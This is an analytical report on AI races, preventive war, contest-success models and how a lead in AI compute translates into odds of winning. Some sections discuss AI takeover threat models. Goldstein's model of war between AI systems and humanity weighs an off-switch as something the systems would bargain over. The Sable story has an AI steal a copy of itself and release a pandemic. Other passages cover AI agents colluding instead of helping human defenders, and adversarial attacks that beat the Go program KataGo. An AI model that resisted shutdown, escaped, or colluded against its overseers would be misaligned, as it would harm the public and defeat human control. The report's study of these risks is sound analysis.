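Several writers fear that a race to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could cause a preventive war. The argument has two main premises, the first being that the winner of the race would gain a decisive strategic advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of whether states would attack each other's AI projects, starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. The second premise is that nobody could make the winner keep its earlier promises. Other states might welcome a superintelligence if they were certain to share in its benefits, but they would have no way to know that they would.

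Secrecy makes the problem worse. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms run inside it or how capable the resulting AI is.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to turn this fear into a form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of such AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same fear to argue against racing. They argue that if superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, trying to get it first greatly raises the risk of war with other great powers.

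Under Powell's condition, the decision to attack depends heavily on how much the attack would destroy. Suppose two states are equally strong today, but one, the leader, will soon be certain to win any war. The other, the follower, attacks only if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake, which seems to rule out a nuclear war. However, this assumes that the follower could still bargain for what war would have destroyed. If the leader could dictate terms, the follower would expect to keep nothing, and a patient government might prefer even a very destructive war. Sabotage destroys much less than war, but it may only delay the leader, whereas war in the model settles the conflict.

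Fearon doubts the first premise. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI is unlikely to let any state safely conquer a nuclear power. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States, despite its tiny economy.

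Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the states bid by running risks. Nuclear weapons widen the bargaining range because they keep the cost of war high even for a state that is sure to win on the battlefield. If war would cost the stronger state 0.9 of the value of the stake, a state with only a 1% chance of victory might keep as much as 0.91 of it. The stronger state then gains much less by concession than its battlefield odds suggest.

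This is the best objection to the argument for preventive war, but the governments involved have to believe it. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but possible, and he accepts that an arms race to protect nuclear forces would carry its own risks.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises practical objections to deterrence by sabotage. The threat may not be credible, intelligence about AI projects is unreliable, and there is no obvious level of capability at which to attack. If progress is gradual, each step may be too small to justify a war. The article proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead, but these also require each state to check what the other is doing.

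### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the same model to a conflict between people and AI systems. Goldstein assumes that the systems have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. The systems would not need their own government, since they could fight something like a civil war.

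Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about their chances in a war, because there would be no earlier wars between them to learn from and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win. But if victory is hard to predict, both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein replies that the two sides may analyse the same evidence very differently, and that people may be overconfident because they think of AI as a tool.

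A shift in power is the more serious problem. AI systems may improve quickly, in sudden jumps, or by redesigning themselves, so humanity could not rely on a deal made while they were weaker. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. Agreeing to an off-switch would weaken the systems in every later negotiation, while allowing them to improve themselves would weaken humanity's position.

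Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or civilians, but AI systems may have neither to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

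The proposed remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and trade between people and AI systems. Goldstein also suggests giving the systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect.

Goldstein accepts that the model doesn't apply if AI becomes vastly more powerful than humanity, just as people don't bargain with ants. The bargaining range helps to explain this, because a side with no chance of victory can keep only as much as the winner would lose by fighting. If that loss is 0.001, the winner has almost no reason to compromise. The argument therefore applies to a period of rough equality, which could be short if AI improves as fast as Goldstein fears.

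AI systems might also be better than states at making commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes systems that bind themselves to a bargaining procedure and let others verify it. A rising AI that could do this might credibly promise its rival 45 a year forever, which would remove the rival's reason for a preventive attack.

But the same ability can cause conflict. If one system commits to getting at least 50% of a resource and another to getting 70%, they may fight even though neither has lied. Conditional commitments could help, such as each system promising to lower its demand if the two clash. Whether people could benefit is also much less clear. They can't yet read an AI system's intentions reliably, and the system would have just as much trouble verifying a human government's promise, which the next government could break.

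## When a side can choose the game

The models described so far assume that the contest has already been chosen. Elo ratings predict the result of a chess game once two players have agreed to play, and Lanchester's laws predict the result of a battle once two armies are fighting. But a side can often influence which contest takes place. A country that expects to lose a land war might instead blockade its enemy, win over the enemy's allies or attack its computer networks.

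### Who picks the arena

The argument that the freedom to choose the game favours the more capable side has three premises. First, many arenas, or kinds of contest, could settle the dispute. Second, the capability gap is wider in some arenas than in others. Third, the more capable side can tell which arena suits it best and make the contest happen there.

Suppose two sides of fixed strength could compete in any of five arenas, in which the stronger side would win 40%, 45%, 52%, 60% and 95% of the time. If the arena is picked at random, the stronger side wins 58% of the time. If the stronger side picks, it wins 95% of the time, and if the weaker side picks, the stronger side wins only 40%.

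Partial control has smaller effects. If the stronger side knows of only two randomly chosen arenas of the five and picks the better one, it wins 71% of the time on average. If the weaker side can close the arena where it would do worst, the stronger side's best chance falls from 95% to 60%. If the two sides take turns ruling out arenas, starting with the weaker side, they end up in the one where the stronger side wins 52% of the time.

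Being able to choose the arena can easily matter more than a small edge in strength. Suppose the stronger side has 1.1 times its rival's strength in an average arena, but the ratio typically rises or falls by a factor of two from one arena to another. If m is 1, so that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the stronger side wins 52% of the time in the average arena. If it can choose among ten arenas, it can usually find one where it wins about 76% of the time, and if it can choose among 100, one where it wins about 86% of the time. If the weaker side chooses, the stronger side's chance falls to about 27% with ten arenas and 16% with 100.

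These figures assume that the chooser knows the odds. Suppose a planner has ten plans, each with a 50% chance of success, and estimates those chances with a typical error of 10 percentage points. The plan that looks best will seem to have about a 65% chance, because it is the one whose chance the planner overestimated most.

Governments seem to misjudge which wars to start. A state that starts a war usually picks the opponent and the time, yet Dan Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won over 70% of the time before 1900 and only about a third of the time since 1945. The earlier figure may partly reflect stronger states attacking weaker ones. The later one suggests that choosing the opponent and the time helps little without good judgement.

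### The argument about superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists several strategic skills in which an AI might far surpass people, including hacking, persuasion, planning and technological research. Bostrom argues that an AI good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other skills even if it did not start out ahead in them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more confident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they compare humanity facing a superintelligence to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. One of their reasons is that a superintelligence could use science people don't yet understand to find strategies nobody anticipates. It could then fight in arenas its opponents don't know exist. In the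 book's main story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

On the book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone playing Stockfish at chess can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. They expect the same to be true of an AI that acts in the real world. The prediction about Stockfish is safe in an ordinary game, but odds chess shows that it also depends on how much material each side starts with.

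An AI's choice of arena would matter most if its skills were uneven, because an AI far ahead in everything could win almost anywhere. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that weak AI systems will combine subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If an AI's skills were uneven, its opponents could also look for an arena where it was weak.

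One reply is that physical work would slow down even a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which imagines a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it spent travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only 2.5 times as fast, and even instant travel would only triple the speed. They answer that a superintelligence would learn more from each experiment and run more at once. Kraus agrees that the gains could be very large, but doubts that new weapons would come easily, especially to an AI only moderately better than people.

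Plans for an unfamiliar arena are also untested. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the argument that extra intelligence brings limited benefits past a certain point, because errors accumulate and each further step of prediction takes far more computation. If so, an AI may know least about its chances in the arenas that would surprise humanity most. It could still win there, but might have to risk everything on a first attempt.

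Defenders can also close arenas. Kraus suggests that AI companies could make it harder to steal a model, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could monitor more capable ones for signs of scheming. If a plan has five steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan works 59% of the time, and a safeguard that halves any one step's chance of success also halves the plan's. But an AI that foresaw the safeguard could switch to another plan, so defenders would have to block every promising route, not just the one in the story.

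Kraus adds that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and some might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate with one another instead. This part of the dispute is about how well people can control AI, so it can't be settled by estimating the superintelligence's own strength.

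### Weak states that refuse the strong side's war

Weaker sides also choose how to fight. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if that side was still at least five times as powerful. This threshold is lower than it sounds, because a state with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers would meet it.

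Arreguín-Toft distinguishes direct strategies, which attack the enemy's ability to fight, from indirect ones, which attack its will. Guerrilla warfare and campaigns against civilians are both indirect. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the wars. When one used a direct approach and the other an indirect one, the weak side won 63%. Wars with opposing approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 when the approaches matched. He argues that delay hurts the strong side because its public and leaders expected a quick victory and lose patience.

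In Vietnam, the United States was about 50 times as powerful as North Vietnam by this measure. American troops were so effective in pitched battles that the North's leaders concluded their regular units would almost always lose. They therefore moved more of their resources into the guerrilla war in the South.

Guerrilla warfare has serious drawbacks. Fighters need a refuge and a supportive population, and they leave their homes and farms in the enemy's hands. A ruthless enemy can take away both the refuge and the support. Russia struggled for almost 30 years to conquer the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, whose fighters ambushed its columns and vanished into the forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually felled thousands of trees and brought up heavy artillery, and resistance soon collapsed. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where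 as many as 28,000 women and children died.

Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title finds that strong sides won 71.5% of 200 such wars, but that their success rate fell steadily. The table shows this decline alongside the article's figures for how often the two sides used opposite approaches.

| Period | Wars the strong side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
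| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 49% | 22% |

Arreguín-Toft links the two trends, but the change in strategy is too small to explain most of the decline in strong sides' success. Weak sides won 24% of wars in which the two sides used matching approaches and 63% of those in which they used opposite ones. At those rates, the increase in opposite-approach wars from 6% to 22% would raise weak sides' overall success rate by only about six percentage points, but it rose by 39.

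The article's percentages also imply that only about 22 wars had opposite approaches, so the 63% is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%. Refusing the strong side's kind of war may improve a weak side's chances a great deal, but around 36 of the weak sides' 50 or so victories came in wars where the approaches matched.

Some of the trend may come from the definition of victory. The article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, and Arreguín-Toft (2007), in *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric conflicts*, accepts that people's understanding of victory may have changed. Weak sides also don't choose strategies at random. A weak side with mountains to hide in and a loyal population is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and those advantages would help it whichever strategy it chose.

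The data also leave out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, which would include many rebellions that governments crushed early. According to Mises Wire, the historian Max Boot concluded that insurgencies still lose most of the time. His conclusion counts against the view that the weaker side should always choose an unconventional strategy, which Small Wars Journal attributes to the writer Malcolm Gladwell.

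### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones at Go

Within a single game, a player can also choose where to compete by steering play into positions that the opponent misjudges. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle, which Elo ratings can't represent.

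The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. The researchers blocked that method and trained a new attacker, which found a better one. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time to save it.

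Searching deeper helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker beat it in 91% of games with a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The new trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. A retrained ring attacker won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

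The researchers then ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. The last attacker won 42% of games at the same depth of search. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, still enough for superhuman play. Building a Go program on a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

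Over the nine rounds, the side that had trained last usually had the advantage. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker usually learned to beat that version. The weaker player therefore needs time to study an opponent that stays the same. An enemy that changes its methods after one defeat would be much harder to exploit.

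### Dividing forces among many fronts

In the 1920s, the mathematician Émile Borel introduced a simple model of choosing where to fight, now known as the Colonel Blotto game. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) describes it as a game in which two sides divide their soldiers among several fronts at the same time, and the side with more soldiers on a front wins it. Neither side sees the other's plan in advance.

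With only two fronts, the weaker side can't win both, because if it has more soldiers than its enemy on one, it must have fewer on the other. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) finds that the weaker side can't win overall even if it knows more about how much each front is worth. In the 10% case, with 110 soldiers against 100, the weaker side still wins one front about 10 times in 11 if both sides play as well as possible. The rest of the time, the stronger side wins both.

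In 2006, Brian Roberson worked out the average results for any number of fronts and any army sizes, according to *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017). If the fronts are equally valuable and there are enough of them, the weaker side should abandon some at random and fight for the rest on equal terms. On average, a side with half its enemy's soldiers abandons half the fronts and wins half of the others, or 25% of the total. The table gives the weaker side's average share of the fronts when both sides play as well as possible.

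| Number of fronts | Outnumbered 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| 6 | 45% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| 20 | 45% | 25% | 17% | 5% |

Extra fronts help a badly outnumbered side because the stronger side can no longer match the weaker side's whole army on every front. The benefit stops once the number of fronts reaches twice the force ratio. When the stronger army is only 10% larger, it wins about 55% of the fronts on average, however many there are. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, has since solved many cases in which the armies consist of indivisible units.

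A side that wants a guarantee needs a far larger advantage. To be certain of winning at least half of ten fronts, it needs about 1.7 times the enemy's soldiers. With 170 soldiers against 100, it can put 17 on each front, and the enemy would need more than 102 to win six. To be certain of winning at least half of 100 fronts, it needs almost twice as many soldiers as the enemy. If it has to hold five particular fronts, it needs a force as large as the enemy's entire army on each of them, which is five times as many soldiers in all.

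People play the game roughly as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Subhasish Chowdhury, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta, players with fewer resources left some fronts empty, while those with more spread theirs over all of them. When the ratio form with m = 1 decided who won each front, both sides divided their resources evenly among the fronts. Under that rule, a side outnumbered 2 to 1 wins a third of the fronts on average instead of a quarter.

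The number of fronts matters much more if the weaker side needs only one breakthrough. Suppose it has 100 soldiers against 110 and sends them all to one of ten fronts at random. The stronger side can match them on only one front, so the attack succeeds at least 90% of the time. Even with 200 soldiers, the stronger side can match them on only two fronts and stops at most a fifth of such attacks. To be sure of stopping them all, it would have to close eight of the ten fronts.

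## What the models say about a lead in AI

Estimating the odds of winning from a lead of a few months in AI takes four steps: converting the lead into a ratio of effective compute, then into a difference in performance on tasks, then into a ratio of strengths in a particular contest, and finally into odds. Researchers have data for the first two steps, but the last two are mostly guesswork.

### Illustration: a three-month lead

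Effective compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Fogelson and colleagues use estimates that each year hardware gives 1.36 times as much computing per dollar, algorithms and data become 2.8 times as efficient, and the leading developers triple their investment. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, so tenfold growth is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, a developer three months ahead of a rival on the same path has 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, times the rival's effective compute. The 10% case corresponds to a lead of only 15 days.

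The ratio of 1.8 implies a small or substantial gain in performance, depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A ratio of 1.8 therefore cuts errors by only 8% or 9%. Another measure is the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. The evaluation group METR found that this length doubled about every seven months, so three months of progress multiplies it by 1.35, which is close to the square root of 1.8.

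The next step, from compute to strength, is the weakest, because nobody has measured how strength in a war, a cyber campaign or a struggle for markets depends on effective compute. The nearest evidence comes from board games, with exponents on compute between 0.55 and 1.3. If strength is proportional to compute, the leader is 1.8 times as strong and wins 64% of the time when the decisiveness exponent, m, is 1. With the same m, the leader wins 57% of the time if strength grows with the square root of compute.

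All the steps fit into one formula:

odds = g^(L × a × m)

Here g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year, L is the lead in years, and strength is proportional to compute raised to the power a. The table keeps g at 10 and L at a quarter of a year.

| Decisiveness exponent (m) | Chance of winning, strength proportional to compute | Chance of winning, strength proportional to its square root |
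|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

Because a and m appear only as a product, an error in one has the same effect as an error in the other. For a 99% chance of winning, L × a × m has to be about 2. With a at 1, that could mean a two-year lead with m at 1, or a three-month lead with m at 8. Hwang's estimates of m from battles, 0.70 and 3.42, would give the three-month leader a 60% or 88% chance of winning if strength is proportional to compute. A contest between AI systems might not resemble either set of battles, however.

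Faster progress makes a lead of the same length a bigger advantage. If AI research sped up tenfold for both sides, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the compute ratio would be about 316. With m at 1, the leader would win 99.7% of the time if strength is proportional to compute, or 95% if it is proportional to the square root of compute. At that speed, Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive is plausible even without a steep win-probability curve, provided the lead lasts.

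The calculation also assumes a single contest and equal numbers. A side with a 57% chance of winning each round has about a 93% chance of winning a series of 101 independent rounds, but attacks that all use the same model on similar defences would tend to succeed or fail together. A rival could also run more copies of a weaker model. RAND's argument for mass relies on the square law, under which 1.33 times as many copies would offset a 1.8-to-1 advantage in quality.

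### How large current leads are

The best-documented leads are those of closed models, which people can use only through the developer, over open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

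Fable 5.2's score is 9% higher than Kimi's. Treating the score as strength gives almost exactly the 10% case, and with m at 1, Fable has a 52% chance of winning. An estimate based on the 93-day lag and the growth of compute gives 57% or 64%. Neither method is obviously right, because the index is meant for comparing models, and nobody has checked how much a point on it changes the chance of winning a contest.

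The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no open-weight model set a new record. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so comparing public releases could understate or overstate a company's real lead. A government would know even less about a rival's secret project.

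Other measures give longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October 2026, roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160, against 171 for the leaders, and warn that some scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

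Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models have trailed by four months on average on Epoch's general index since January 2026. They were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident.

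The closed developers are much closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the general index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI equates an average gap of 8 points with four months, so a 3-point gap is about six weeks.

The table converts these lags into odds on the assumptions of the illustration, with tenfold growth a year and m at 1.

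| Gap | Lag | Compute ratio | Chance, proportional strength | Chance, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google behind the leaders, general index | 6 weeks | 1.3 | 57% | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind Fable 5.2 | 93 days | 1.8 | 64% | 57% |
| Amazon Ergo behind Fable 5.2 | 177 days | 3.1 | 75% | 64% |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 3.5 | 78% | 65% |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 5.6 | 85% | 70% |

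None of these leads gives close to a 99% chance of winning when m is 1. But the choice of test changes the result considerably, and a leader that can choose where to compete would pick an area where its lead is widest.

### One gap, several sizes

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The highest score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

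Fable 5.2 therefore completes about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra, but it has only a quarter fewer failures, because it fails on 59% of projects instead of 79%. If the two compete for each project, succeed or fail independently, and toss a coin when both succeed or both fail, Fable 5.2 wins 60% of the projects. It wins 73% of those where exactly one of them succeeds. Anthropic also makes Opus 5.5, so part of the gap is between two models from the same company. The full gap matters to a customer, who can buy the better model, but it is not the same as the gap between the two developers.

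Easy tests can hide a capability gap. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the base difficulty of the strategy video game Slay the Spire, so even a perfect player could do only two percentage points better. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of runs, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

The length of a task has the same effect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, which makes the closed models' tasks 1.74 times as long. Combined with METR's data on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, this estimate implies that on tasks the closed model completes half the time, the open one succeeds 38% of the time. On tasks a tenth as long, the rates are 88% and 82%, and on tasks a hundredth as long they are 98% and 97%, so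 someone with only short tasks to do would hardly notice the difference.

### Whether the gap closes in the long run

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether the difference in performance grows if the leader keeps increasing its spending and a follower does not. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. At the growth rates they use, the follower's effective compute rises 3.8-fold a year and the leader's 11-fold, so the ratio between them nearly triples every year.

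Their answer depends on how performance, P, rises with effective compute, C. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually disappears for any two exponential growth rates, however different. In symbols, for growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting level C0,

P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t grows

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C tends to zero (the proof adds a mild condition that rules out erratic curves). The threshold is log log C because one logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. The leader's line is steeper, but the ratio of the two lines settles at a constant. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap does not vanish. Very few useful measures grow more slowly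 than this, so in practice a measure is usually meek only if it has an upper limit.

A win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, even if the Bradley–Terry strength behind it can grow without limit. In the table, two developers start with equal strength and face an opponent 100 times as strong. Strength is proportional to effective compute, and only the leader's spending grows.

| Years | Leader against the fixed opponent | Follower against the fixed opponent | Leader against follower |
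|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 13% | 90% |
| 4 | 99% | 68% | 99% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The gap against the fixed opponent peaks at about 61 points after a little under three years, then closes. Fogelson and colleagues warn of this pattern, since any gap that starts and ends at zero must first widen, and it may stay wide for years. Meanwhile, the leader's chance of beating the follower directly keeps rising.

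Accuracy per step has a ceiling, but a closely related measure, the length of task a model can complete, does not. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. The difference in accuracy is less than one percentage point and will shrink as both models approach 100%. But if a task fails at the first mistake, the first model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps and the second of finishing 693.

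Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if the capability that matters has a ceiling, export controls on chips only delay a rival, but if it doesn't, they can keep the rival behind indefinitely. A state that only wants to deter an attack may need to reach a fixed threshold, as North Korea has with its nuclear weapons, and a slower developer can eventually reach it, whereas a state that needs to defeat the leader in a direct contest has no fixed target. The argument assumes that algorithmic progress spreads. If the leading developers keep more of it secret, followers catch up later.

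Fogelson and colleagues note that rewards that depend on rank are an exception. If a government gives its whole contract to the best model, the leader gets everything even when its advantage is too small to matter to the user. Their test can't handle such a reward because it looks at one developer at a time, while the reward depends on both developers' performance. When luck affects the ranking, they suggest win rates or Elo ratings, which again raises the question of which contest success function to use.

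### Races in which the best team simply wins

The best-known formal model of an AI race assumes the steepest possible curve. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, however small its lead, and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

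Suppose each team knows every team's capability and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A leader who is 0.1 ahead can guarantee victory only with a safety level of 0.1 or less. At any higher level, the second team could win by choosing a level slightly more than 0.1 below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses 0.1 and wins, but the outcome is a disaster 90% of the time. If the teams were less hostile, so that each valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.2.

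These figures come largely from the step in the curve. The table shows the same example recalculated with Hirshleifer's difference form, in which k sets how strongly a difference in scores affects each team's chance of winning. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the other's choice.

| Curve | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
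| k = 2 | 53% | 1.00 | 2% |
| k = 4 | 53% | 0.54 | 50% |
| k = 20 | 65% | 0.14 | 88% |
| Highest score always wins | 100% | 0.10 | 90% |

When the curve relating capability gap to chance of winning is flat, cutting safety improves the leader's chance so little that the leader doesn't do it. As the curve gets steeper, the same teams with the same lead go from near-safety to near-certain disaster. The model's warning about racing therefore depends on the assumption that small advantages decide the race.

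### Races with rounds and chance

Later models spread the race over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams need a certain number of development rounds to finish. A team that ignores safety moves faster and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game and contains two curves. In each round, the teams split the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed, as in the ratio form with m = 1. The final prize goes to whichever team finishes first, and safe teams that finish together share it.

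A small edge matters far more under the second curve. If ignoring safety makes a team 10% faster, the team gets 52% of the market income in each round, but the whole final prize. Considering only the prize, and leaving out the cost of precautions, a team that would otherwise share it equally should accept any risk of disaster below 50%. The limit would be 4.5% if the team's chance of the prize were proportional to its speed, and 19% with m at 5.

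Economists' models of patent races treat discovery itself as random. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm makes its breakthrough at a random time, and more research makes an early breakthrough more likely. If the rate of discovery is proportional to research, the firms' odds of winning follow the ratio form with m at 1, as in Baye and Hoppe's model, and a small edge in research helps little. But Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a tiny head start can be enough to win when the follower has no way to leapfrog the leader, because the follower sees that it will lose and drops out. A small lead can therefore decide a race even if it would add little to the leader's chances against a rival who kept going.

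*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on this work by separating three reasons laboratories race: they are impatient, each bears only part of the risk it creates, and they compete for the prize. Only the third depends on the win-probability curve, so a flatter curve would weaken the incentive to race without removing it. The model holds each laboratory's share of research fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a lead helps a laboratory get further ahead.

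The same paper describes two other models from 2026. In one, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance towards a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Agreeing on a slower pace is harder when they can hide their capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also cites a 2025 RAND study that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. The basic version of that game leaves out the size of a lead, so it can explain why both sides race but can't be used to estimate who will win.

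The models disagree about whether a follower gives up or takes more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with human participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development while watching a rival's progress. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Unsafe development gave those behind a chance to catch up, which the follower in Fudenberg's 1983 race lacks. If governments and companies behave the same way, a leader whose advantage gives it only a 57% or 64% chance of winning may still provoke its rival into cutting safety.
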